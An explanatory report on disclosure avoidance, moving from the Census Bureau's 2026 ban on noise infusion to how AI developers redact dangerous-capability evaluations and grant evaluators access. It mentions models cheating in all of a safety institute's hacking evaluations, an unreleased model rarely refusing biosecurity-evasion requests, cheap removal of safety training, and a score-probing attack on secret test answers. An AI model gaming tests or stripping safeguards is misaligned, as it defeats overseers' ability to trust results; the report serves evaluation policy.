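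In a table with more towns and industries, the agency would still have to hide at least four figures, at the corners of a rectangle. Even then, if every firm has at least one worker, readers can work out from the totals that the South Bend bottler has between 1 and 7. The owner of any of the four firms can use their own workforce to calculate the other three. If the agency later publishes the total for public companies, anyone can do the same. The agency therefore has to check each hidden figure against every related table it has published or plans to publish.

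### The 2026 order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, makes coarsening the preferred method for all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It bans noise infusion and allows suppression only as "a last resort", when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. The order doesn't override any law, so the Census Bureau's duty of confidentiality under Title 13 still applies.

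The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, and it does not mention swapping or synthetic data. The Census Bureau banned those through its own interpretation of the order, set out in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, describes a more detailed Bureau rule from July 31, under which staff may still use synthetic data for purposes such as filling in missing answers, but not as the final protection for a published product.

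The rule also allows probabilistic rounding if a Bureau committee approves it for each product, except in products from the 2030 census. This method might round 17 down to 15 three times out of five and up to 20 the other two times, so that the results average 17. The Bureau classes it as coarsening, but it changes published figures at random, so it is hard to distinguish in principle from noise.

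### Accuracy, trust and the objections

The Bureau's stated reason is that noise raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. According to Hart, who heads the non-profit Data Foundation, Acting Director George Cook told a meeting of statisticians in August that the Bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". One argument at the meeting was that users can see and allow for coarsening and suppression more easily than noise. This argument has some merit, because anyone can see that a withheld figure is missing, while someone who finds residents on an underwater block may not know whether noise or an ordinary mistake put them there.

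Political opponents of the 2020 method had been harsher. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) quotes Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy organisation founded by White House budget director Russ Vought. "The government took real communities and replaced them with statistical fiction," Osborne wrote.

Under the ban, the Bureau can protect people only by publishing coarser figures or withholding figures. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that rural areas, tribal areas and neighbourhoods will lose the most. Kansas, for example, has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, where even county figures might be hard to publish. A school district that plans using counts by single year of age might get only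 five- or ten-year age groups. Local officials could apply to use the confidential records in a secure research centre, but many rural governments have no centre nearby and no staff to send.

Desfontaines adds in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the reconstruction attack. If that is right, the permitted methods will give users less useful data for the same protection. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient.

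Others object to how the department made the decision. The order took effect immediately, without public comment. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) describes it as apparently unprecedented in overriding the statistical agencies' technical expertise. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), notes that the order left most implementation decisions for later, including which products it covered.

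APDU reports that some critics of the 2020 method have also expressed deep concerns about losing information on their communities. This is consistent with their earlier position. Critics such as Ruggles had argued that the 2010 tables exposed very little, and the Bureau had protected those tables by swapping, which it may no longer use. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, sent a letter about delayed data in September, and IPUMS, the data project that Ruggles founded, was among the organisations that signed it. The letter asked the department to resolve the problem but did not ask it to withdraw the order.

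Dwork and her co-signers suspect a political motive. The Center for Renewing America, an influential group, had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. Publishing data that allowed this would break the law, and the Bureau's leaders told the August meeting that their reading of the confidentiality rules hadn't changed. The complaint doesn't establish why the department acted.

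### What has happened since

The best-documented effect so far is a delay in releasing results from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's yearly survey of topics such as income, housing and health insurance. In August 2026 the Bureau announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was assessing the order's impact, according to a notice quoted by The Census Project. It released them on October 29, according to the Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026). That was about seven weeks later in the year than the date scheduled for the previous set, which the Bureau's *What's New with the ACS Program* listed as September 11, 2025.

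The main one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, and a supplement covers those with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau, 2026). Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates. In mid-October, neither the five-year estimates nor the survey's public microdata had a release date (Census State Data Centers, 2026). On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027.

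Bureau leaders told the August meeting that the order wasn't leading them to discontinue any products. They expect the survey to comply fully by 2029. The Quarterly Financial Report, on company finances, will go back to suppression. Most economic indicators already use suppression and won't change methods. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has also made coarsening its preferred method.

For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish demonstration data in mid-2027 and use the public's comments to choose its methods. It describes census data as the hardest to protect because of their scale and detail. According to Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the administration is circulating a draft rule that would remove race and ethnicity from the main census form, and the Bureau lists privacy among the reasons for reconsidering these questions.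 Removing them would eliminate the risk of disclosing people's answers about race and ethnicity from that form, but it would also leave data users without those answers.

The ban on noise applies to what the Bureau publishes officially, with an exception for some state data. About a dozen states supply employment records under agreements that require the Bureau to add noise, and it will keep doing so until the states agree to new terms. Outside researchers who work on confidential records in a research data center may also publish noisy results, with a disclaimer that the views are their own. Bureau employees may do the same in journal articles, working papers and conference talks.

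### The lawsuits

Opponents of differential privacy had gone to court first. In March 2021, Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using it in the redistricting data, and 16 other states filed a brief in support. A federal court refused the request in June, according to Georgetown CCF. Alabama then dropped the suit, and the Bureau released the data in August.

In September 2025, two Republican youth organisations and their leaders sued in Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds later joined them. They challenged differential privacy and *imputation*, the practice of filling in missing answers with statistical estimates. The Bureau had used imputation to estimate how many people lived in nursing homes, dormitories and similar places that had supplied no count. The plaintiffs argued that the two methods had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. They wanted a new 2020 census report and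 a ban on both methods in 2030.

In February 2026, three judges of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They had four years to sue after the Bureau's conduct, which ended no later than August 12, 2021, when it released the redistricting data, and they missed that deadline by about five weeks. The judges didn't decide whether differential privacy was lawful. Florida can't have lost a seat because of the noise, since the Bureau added none to the state totals that determine seats.

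The plaintiffs filed a new complaint that focused on imputation. In July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed that complaint too, finding that they had no standing to sue and were still too late. They appealed in August, according to the Supreme Court docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026).

By then the department they were suing had given them part of what they wanted. Its June 4 order ruled out differential privacy for the 2030 census, which no court had done.

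### Who should decide

At the August meeting, session chair Michael Hawes called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart agreed from the floor and pointed out that the Bureau had long presented epsilon as a technical matter, although it reflected a judgment about how much risk was acceptable.

This helps explain why the 2020 method was so vulnerable. The Bureau could defend its algorithm well, and it consulted users about accuracy. But a committee of career executives chose the privacy-loss budget, and no elected official or political appointee had to defend that choice in public. The method's drawbacks were also easier to see than its benefits. Desfontaines observes that it made inaccuracies much more transparent than swapping had, and therefore impossible to ignore.

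The order has a different weakness. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* describes the order as both a policy choice about acceptable risk and an instruction about methods, and warns that policy ambitions can exceed what methods can deliver. A department can reasonably decide to publish less in exchange for more accuracy. But by banning a whole family of methods for every product, the department also prevented its statisticians from using noise where it would give the most accurate result.

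An AI developer could avoid both mistakes by having its senior leaders decide and publicly defend how much risk to accept, and letting its evaluators choose the redactions. The leaders would need to approve that level of risk before an omission made the report controversial, because otherwise they could easily disown it as a technical decision.

### Where noise could help AI evaluators

Reports on AI models rely almost entirely on coarsening, as in Anthropic's capability bands, and withholding, as in SecureBio's redacted quotation. Adding noise to scores could be useful, particularly when an evaluator wants to keep a test's answers secret.

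Suppose an evaluator has a secret test of 322 yes-or-no questions and tells developers only how many their models got right. A developer could submit a set of answers, then resubmit it with one answer changed. If the score rises by one, the new answer is correct, and if it falls by one, the old answer was. Repeating this for every question would reveal the whole answer key. Random errors of a few questions in each score would defeat this attack. But Dinur and Nissim's result suggests that a developer with several hundred submissions and a cleverer method could still recover most of the answers unless the errors approached √322, or about 18 questions. Errors that large would make the scores much less informative, so the evaluator would probably do better with a little noise and a strict limit on submissions.

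A little noise would make test scores only slightly less precise, because they already vary by chance. If a model has a 52% chance of answering each of 322 questions correctly, its score will typically be off by about 2.8 percentage points. Adding noise with a typical size of 1 point raises that to about 3.0.

Noise would be a bad choice when a score is close to a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards, since a random error could put the score on the wrong side. Letting a developer add the noise would also be a bad choice, because the developer wants its model to look safe and readers couldn't easily check that an error in its favour was random. An outside evaluator could add the noise and publish its typical size, much as the Bureau published epsilon.

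The developer has to withhold a dangerous procedure or describe it more generally, because adding noise can't make it safe to publish. General descriptions can fail in the same way as the brewery totals. If a developer's report groups its test tasks by organism and an evaluator's report groups the same tasks by technique, someone who reads both may be able to work out the individual tasks.

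## Deciding which details of a dangerous-capability evaluation to publish

AI developers mostly protect hazardous results by withholding them or reporting them in less detail, so they have to decide how to treat each part of a report, from the description of the threat to the transcripts. Two schemes from 2025 give advice on this for biological tests, one from the developers' industry body and the other mainly from outside researchers who want to be able to check developers' claims. Their advice is consistent for most parts of a report but conflicts on how much to say about the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model.

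### The Forum's tiers and the STREAM standard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of an evaluation among three audiences.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general method, participants, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks |
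| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and ways of enhancing the model's abilities |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

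The tiers reflect preliminary thinking among the Frontier Model Forum's member companies, which drew on discussions with experts. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The brief is dated March 18, 2025, and the Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no revised version.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets in full, half a point for each it meets only at the minimum level, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, because readers may not look elsewhere. A high score shows that the developer described its tests well, but the tests could still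 be poor and the model could still be dangerous.

Under STREAM, a developer may omit hazardous detail from its report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that party about the omitted detail.

### What checkers need and what attackers could use

| Part of the report | What a checker needs | What an attacker could use |
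|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might misuse the model, for what, and which obstacle it would remove | A complete route to harm with the main obstacle marked |
| Test method | The number and type of questions, and how the testers graded answers | Very little, unless the tasks follow the steps of a real attack |
| Sample question | A sense of how hard and how relevant the test is | The name of an organism or technique, or the correct answer |
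| Score | The average, the best run and the margin of error | Which model to choose, and for which task |
| Human baseline | Who the experts were and whether they took the same test | Almost nothing |
| Elicitation effort | The prompts, tools, computing budget and working hours | A ready-made way to get more out of the model |
| Transcripts | What the model did, and whether it cheated or hit a technical fault | The dangerous answers themselves |
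| Weaknesses found | How often safeguards failed, and whether the developer has fixed them | A working way past the safeguards |

A published threat model can be informative without giving readers a plan for an attack. An invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. This is enough detail for a checker to ask whether a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that one model may have different safeguards on different platforms, so a developer should assess each version separately.

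NTI (2026), a security organisation that has set up a working group on biological evaluations, requires more of an evaluator who wants to infer a change in risk. The evaluator has to specify the attacker, the setting and the pathway to harm, and show that the model would weaken a bottleneck in that pathway. NTI warns that higher scores on knowledge tests may provide little evidence of increased risk. Someone checking the evaluation therefore has good reason to ask for the pathway, but that is also the part an attacker would most want.

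*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment, asks developers to publish their risk models step by step, with the dangerous information redacted. It gave one developer 10% on this item because the developer named a threshold without explaining how its model might lead to harm. The Frontier Model Forum would share complete threat models only within trusted networks and keep those for the gravest threats mostly private. A developer could reasonably publish the type of attacker, their resources and the general obstacle they face, and show the full pathway to harm only to people who need it to judge the test.

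Details of the test method are usually harmless, and leaving them out can mislead readers. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti report that OpenAI gave its o3 model an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1, so there appeared to be no progress. On the version SecureBio recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

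Even minor technical details can affect a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions that some models copied a literal dollar sign into their answers, so the scoring process counted clear choices as missing. A reader who doesn't know this might mistake a formatting problem for a lack of biology knowledge.

Both schemes call for at least one sample question with its hazardous parts redacted. STREAM's invented example removes the name of the pathogen and more than 1,000 words of the answer. A reader can still see that the question required a detailed laboratory protocol and was about average in difficulty for the test. Publishing one question is also much less likely to contaminate future training data than publishing the whole test.

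Testers can sometimes avoid redaction by designing the task around harmless substitutes. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory exercise that used three benign organisms in place of dangerous ones. A developer can describe such a task more openly, but readers must assume that skill with the harmless organisms is evidence of skill with the dangerous ones.

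The human baseline may be the detail in the table most worth publishing, because it helps the checker a lot and the attacker hardly at all. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was imperfect, since the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. But a health official would surely want to know that the model performed at about expert level, and the original charts didn't show that.

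Neither scheme requires developers to publish transcripts, although transcripts are often the best evidence of what a score means. A model can score too high by cheating, or fail a task it could otherwise do because a tool is broken. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

Reporting how many steps a model completes is a partial substitute. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack with 32 steps, the model completed 22 on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. Readers can see how far each model got without learning its methods. A developer could also report how many transcripts its staff read and in how many they found cheating or technical faults.

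The timing of publication matters most for weaknesses in safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. SecureBio received access to the unreleased OpenAI model on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

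OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its account on December 2. Outsiders learned what kind of safeguard had failed and how badly, and that OpenAI had responded. The early version was never on sale, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the account gave attackers little they could use.

This sequence fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice, which allows developers to share information about a weakness more widely once they have fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months. GovAI recommends that developers also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the model performs without them. For instance, a developer could say that skilled testers needed 40 hours to bypass the safeguards, without publishing the prompt that worked.

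Disclosing some weaknesses embarrasses a developer more than it helps an attacker. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It also downgraded its February verdict. Once a developer has closed a gap like this, reading about it helps an attacker little but shows a checker how reliable the developer's controls are in practice.

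### How much to say about elicitation

*Elicitation* is what testers do to draw out a model's best performance, such as rewriting prompts, supplying tools, retraining the model or giving it more time. The AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. Readers can therefore learn little from a low score unless they know how hard the testers tried to raise it.

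The two schemes conflict most clearly over elicitation methods. The Frontier Model Forum puts these in Tier 2 because publishing them could help people misuse a model. In its brief, the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted the methods to be public but says there wasn't enough consensus. It suggests that developers might publish the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

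*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a higher minimum. For each test, a developer must briefly describe the prompts and how it generated answers, and state which tools and supporting software the model had. Full credit requires much more detail, including computing limits, technical settings and, if possible, example prompts. A developer that followed the Forum's suggestion literally for a private test, and published only the hours and a phrase like "tool use", would not meet this minimum. It could still earn the points by giving the details to an independent party that vouches for the quality of the work.

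The Forum's brief is hard to apply consistently. It recommends publishing methods "in full" for public benchmarks, which seems to include elicitation, but it puts model enhancements in Tier 2 with no exception for those benchmarks.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict between informing outsiders and limiting hazard by describing the testers' effort without publishing their exact methods. The description can cover the number of runs, the computing power used, the hours worked, the kinds of tools and whether the testers retrained the model. It would leave out the exact prompts, the retraining data and any specially written software. Outside reviewers can learn a good deal from this description alone. For example, if a developer spent two afternoons on a task that a determined criminal might work on for months, reviewers will know not to trust a reassuring score.

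The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how much a developer can disclose in this way. It states that testers ran every automated benchmark three times, used each model's highest available reasoning setting, and allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output per call (a token is a word or part of a word). It also names the three models that graded some of the answers. The developer had rated Beam's effect on biological risk as limited, so it had less reason to worry about publishing these details than the developer of a more dangerous model would.

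Some recipes don't need protection either, because they use open-source tools that an attacker can already download. STREAM allows testers to name such a tool instead of describing it. The case for secrecy is strongest when a new method makes a model much more dangerous and skilled outsiders would struggle to find it. As Reed and colleagues point out, developers may also keep elicitation methods secret because they are commercially valuable. An independent party that sees the details could say which reason applies.

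### How developers' reports have scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because the reports were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

Counting criteria met only partially, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Opus report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Developers could improve a lot by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison were met at least partially by at least one report, and 8 were met fully.

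None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They all lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Hazard can't explain the last omission, because telling readers that a score above 60% would have triggered stronger safeguards gives an attacker nothing useful. But it does make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

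These scores have limitations because Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who assigned them, helped write STREAM and were grading reports that came out before the standard did. Two of them independently assessed most of the tests, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond. They acknowledge that other reasonable people might have given different grades.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for reports from 2026, but individual reports show some progress. In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it rated the model below its CB-2 band partly because the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model out of that band. Readers can infer that overcoming those weaknesses would count towards a higher rating, although this is less precise than a threshold set in advance. NTI's working group plans to define what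 a report must contain for outsiders to reproduce or validate a result, so the standard for a good report is still changing.

### A withheld score that readers can calculate

Withholding the sensitive part of a report isn't enough to protect it, because readers can combine the published parts to work it out. Suppose a developer runs a 200-question test covering four topics and publishes the overall score and three of the topic scores, but withholds the fourth because the topic is sensitive. Readers who know how many questions each topic has can calculate the missing score.

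| Topic | Questions | Published score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| C | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| D | 20 | Withheld | ? |
| Whole test | 200 | 61% | 122 |

The model answered 122 questions correctly, of which 60 + 36 + 16 = 112 were on the first three topics. It therefore answered 10 of the 20 questions on topic D correctly, or 50%. The same kind of subtraction exposed the four firms in the brewery example.

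The developer could also withhold the score for topic C. Readers could work out only that the model got 26 of the 60 questions on C and D right, so its score on D could be anything from 0% to 100%. Alternatively, the developer could round every published score to the nearest 5 percentage points. The overall score would become 60%, the other three would stay the same, and the score on D could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. Withholding the score for C protects D better than rounding does, but gives readers less information about C.

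An external evaluator could undo either precaution. If the developer publishes only the scores for A, B and C, and an evaluator publishes an overall score for the same test, readers can again work out the score for topic D by subtraction. Their result would be less reliable, because a model's score varies between runs. An error of one percentage point in the overall score, or two questions, would shift the estimate for D by 10 points. The developer and the evaluator should still compare drafts before either publishes.

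Before taking any of these precautions, the developer should ask what an attacker would do with the 50% figure. The number itself may be harmless, but the topic's name could still create an attention hazard. In that case, the developer could group the questions differently.

Irregular grouped its hacking challenges by difficulty in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges, Astra's rate was more than double Sol's. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, Elite. These figures show how much the newer model improved without revealing which kinds of target it attacks best.

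### When silence gives away the result

The developer in the example decided to withhold topic D because of its subject. If it had based the decision on the score, the omission could have revealed something about the result. For example, if it withheld scores only on topics where the model beat human experts, anyone who knew this rule could tell from a missing score that the model had beaten the experts on that topic.

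The Frontier Model Forum's tiers allow for decisions of this kind. They mark eight of their 18 categories as depending on the results, including the models tested, the example tasks and the main findings. For instance, developers should normally name the model they tested, but not if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. If a developer that usually names its models withholds a name, readers will probably infer that the results revealed such a weakness.

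The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, sceptical buyers will treat silence as a bad sign. The sellers with the best goods disclose their quality first. The best of those who remain then have a reason to disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. Readers of an AI report can likewise suspect that a missing result is a dangerous one. The inference is weaker here, because a developer may have honest reasons to withhold a harmless result, such as protecting a test it wants to reuse. Even so, a strong hint about which topic to try may be enough for an attacker.

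Computer scientists have found a solution for databases that answer a series of questions. In *Simulatable Auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) imagine a database that refuses a question only when the answer would reveal someone's exact value. The database holds three people's numbers. A user asks for their sum and gets the answer 15, then asks for the largest number, and the database refuses.

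The refusal reveals all three numbers. The largest can't be less than 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it were more than 5, the answer wouldn't reveal whose number it was or determine the other two, so the database would have returned it. The largest must therefore be exactly 5, which means that all three are 5.

Their solution is to base each refusal only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already knows. Since 5 is a possible answer and would reveal everything, the database must refuse to give the largest number, whatever it really is. The user could have predicted this refusal, so they learn nothing from it. But the database sometimes refuses unnecessarily. If the largest number were 12, it could have answered without revealing anyone's exact value.

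A developer can apply the same principle by setting its report's format before it runs the tests. It could decide never to publish separate scores for certain topics, regardless of how the model does. A missing score would then reveal only that the topic is sensitive, which most attackers could guess.

But a fixed format can deprive readers of reassuring evidence. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer has less to hide in that case, and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. The advice is sensible, but following it makes the amount of detail depend on the result.

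A developer can safely vary how much detail it publishes if the amount depends only on a result that it publishes anyway. For example, it could prepare two formats in advance, a detailed one for models below a danger threshold and a shorter one for models above it. Every report would state which side of the threshold the model was on, so readers would learn nothing more from the choice of format. But if a developer removes one topic or hides one model's name because of a result it hasn't published, readers could infer that result from the omission.

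No format can cover every possible discovery. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that would fill in a five-part form each time it withheld something. The form would cover who could misuse the information, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, the level of disclosure, and when to reconsider. A public log would show that a restriction existed, the kind of material it covered, and who approved it. The aim is to prevent people from using hazard as an excuse to withhold information selectively.

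But the log could create the same problem as the blank. If an entry appeared a week after testers received a new model, readers could guess what had happened. Publishing entries in batches, on a regular schedule and under broad categories, would make guessing harder. Readers also need to know how much each omission matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators explain whether any redactions affect their conclusions, which they can usually do without revealing what they removed.

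### Three real releases

Two teams wrote papers about how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals, one for *Science* and one for *Nature*. In late 2011, a US advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider this if scientists with a legitimate need could still get the full methods, but no system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the information. Export controls and freedom of information law made it hard to create one quickly.

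Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June. The board had identified what it wanted to withhold, but its plan depended on a channel that nobody had built. By then the dispute had also made the papers far more famous.

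Wittmann and colleagues handled a similar problem more successfully in a 2025 *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The paper reported weaknesses in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers told the software's makers first, so that fixes could be ready before publication. The journal published the main findings, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, took charge of the sensitive data and code.

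Researchers who want this material tell IBBIS who they are and why they need it. If reviewers approve the request, the researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement sorts the material by hazard, allows the release of material that is no longer dangerous, and provides for a successor if IBBIS can't continue. This is essentially the channel that the H5N1 papers lacked, and it is a working version of Tier 2 run by an organisation that doesn't sell AI models.

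Better AI could make it less effective to publish a paper but share its code only with vetted people. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, and what this means for controlled access. If an agent can recreate the code from the paper, vetting protects very little. Before release, a publisher could test this by giving an agent the public version and seeing how much of the code it can rebuild.

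The UK's AI Security Institute faced a different choice with its hacking test of December 1, 2026. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) links to a full public paper on how OpenAI's models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

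Zero Energy is a fictional company, so an evaluator can publish more about it without showing criminals how to break into a particular victim's network. If a model found a flaw in software that real companies use, the evaluator would still need to warn the manufacturer before publishing. The time and cost figures might encourage an attacker, but defenders need them to judge how common such attacks could become. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

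The test conditions matter as much as the score. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and notes that the results don't show what the models would do with safeguards on, as in the public versions. According to Thesis9, the simulation also had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Without these facts, readers would probably overestimate what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

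## Choosing how deep an outsider's access to a model should go

Outsiders can learn more about a model when its developer lets them use, see and change more of it. An ordinary customer, for example, couldn't have repeated the AI Security Institute's hacking test, because customers can't switch off a model's cyber safeguards. But every extra kind of access also gives a careless or dishonest outsider more to leak, steal or misuse.

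### Using a model without owning a copy

A trained model is both a file of numbers, called *weights*, that anyone who has it can copy, and a tool that people can use by running it on a computer. Shevlane bases the case for structured access on this distinction. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests to the model, they can use it without getting what they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

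The arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the model or building their own version, since anyone with the file could retrain it to ignore its restrictions. Laboratories that print DNA for customers similarly screen each order and keep the printing equipment themselves.

The Census Bureau's research data centers give outsiders this kind of access to confidential records, and Shevlane suggests something similar for AI. An outside researcher would send the developer a program that analyses the inside of a model, and the developer would run it and send back the results.

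Developers of *open-weight* models give up this control by letting anyone download the file. Like an agency that has posted a public microdata file, they can't recall the copies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do only while it hosts the model itself: watch for misuse, limit how much people use it, close accounts, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how safe the altered copies that people may use are.

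Giving copies only to approved people is not much safer. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

Open weights have advantages for outside scrutiny, though. Anyone can examine the full model without the developer's permission, and others can repeat the work on the same version. Toh and Jain would keep these benefits for less capable models and restrict access to the most capable ones.

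Structured access also leaves much of the power with the developer, which decides who may examine its product and how closely. Shevlane acknowledges this and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Shevlane also doubts that releasing a model to everyone would spread power evenly, since making handcuffs widely available, for example, doesn't give everyone the power to make arrests. That is a reply to people who want open weights for the sake of equality, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose access depends on the goodwill of the company being tested.

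### Access to the model, information and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With *black-box* access to a model, evaluators send requests and see the outputs. *Grey-box* access also lets them see or change some of the internals, and *white-box* access lets them see and change all the internals. Even a black-box evaluator may have much more access than a customer, because the developer can turn off the filters around the model and supply a version that doesn't refuse requests.

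Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests and outputs, a version without refusals, reasoning traces, and filters that evaluators can turn off | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, and the filters' responses | All internal activity, custom methods of retraining, and direct access to the filters |
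| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, and how well its safeguards work | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, and how it connects the model to tools and data | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
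| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The authors proposed these levels themselves, based partly on what companies had publicly reported. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

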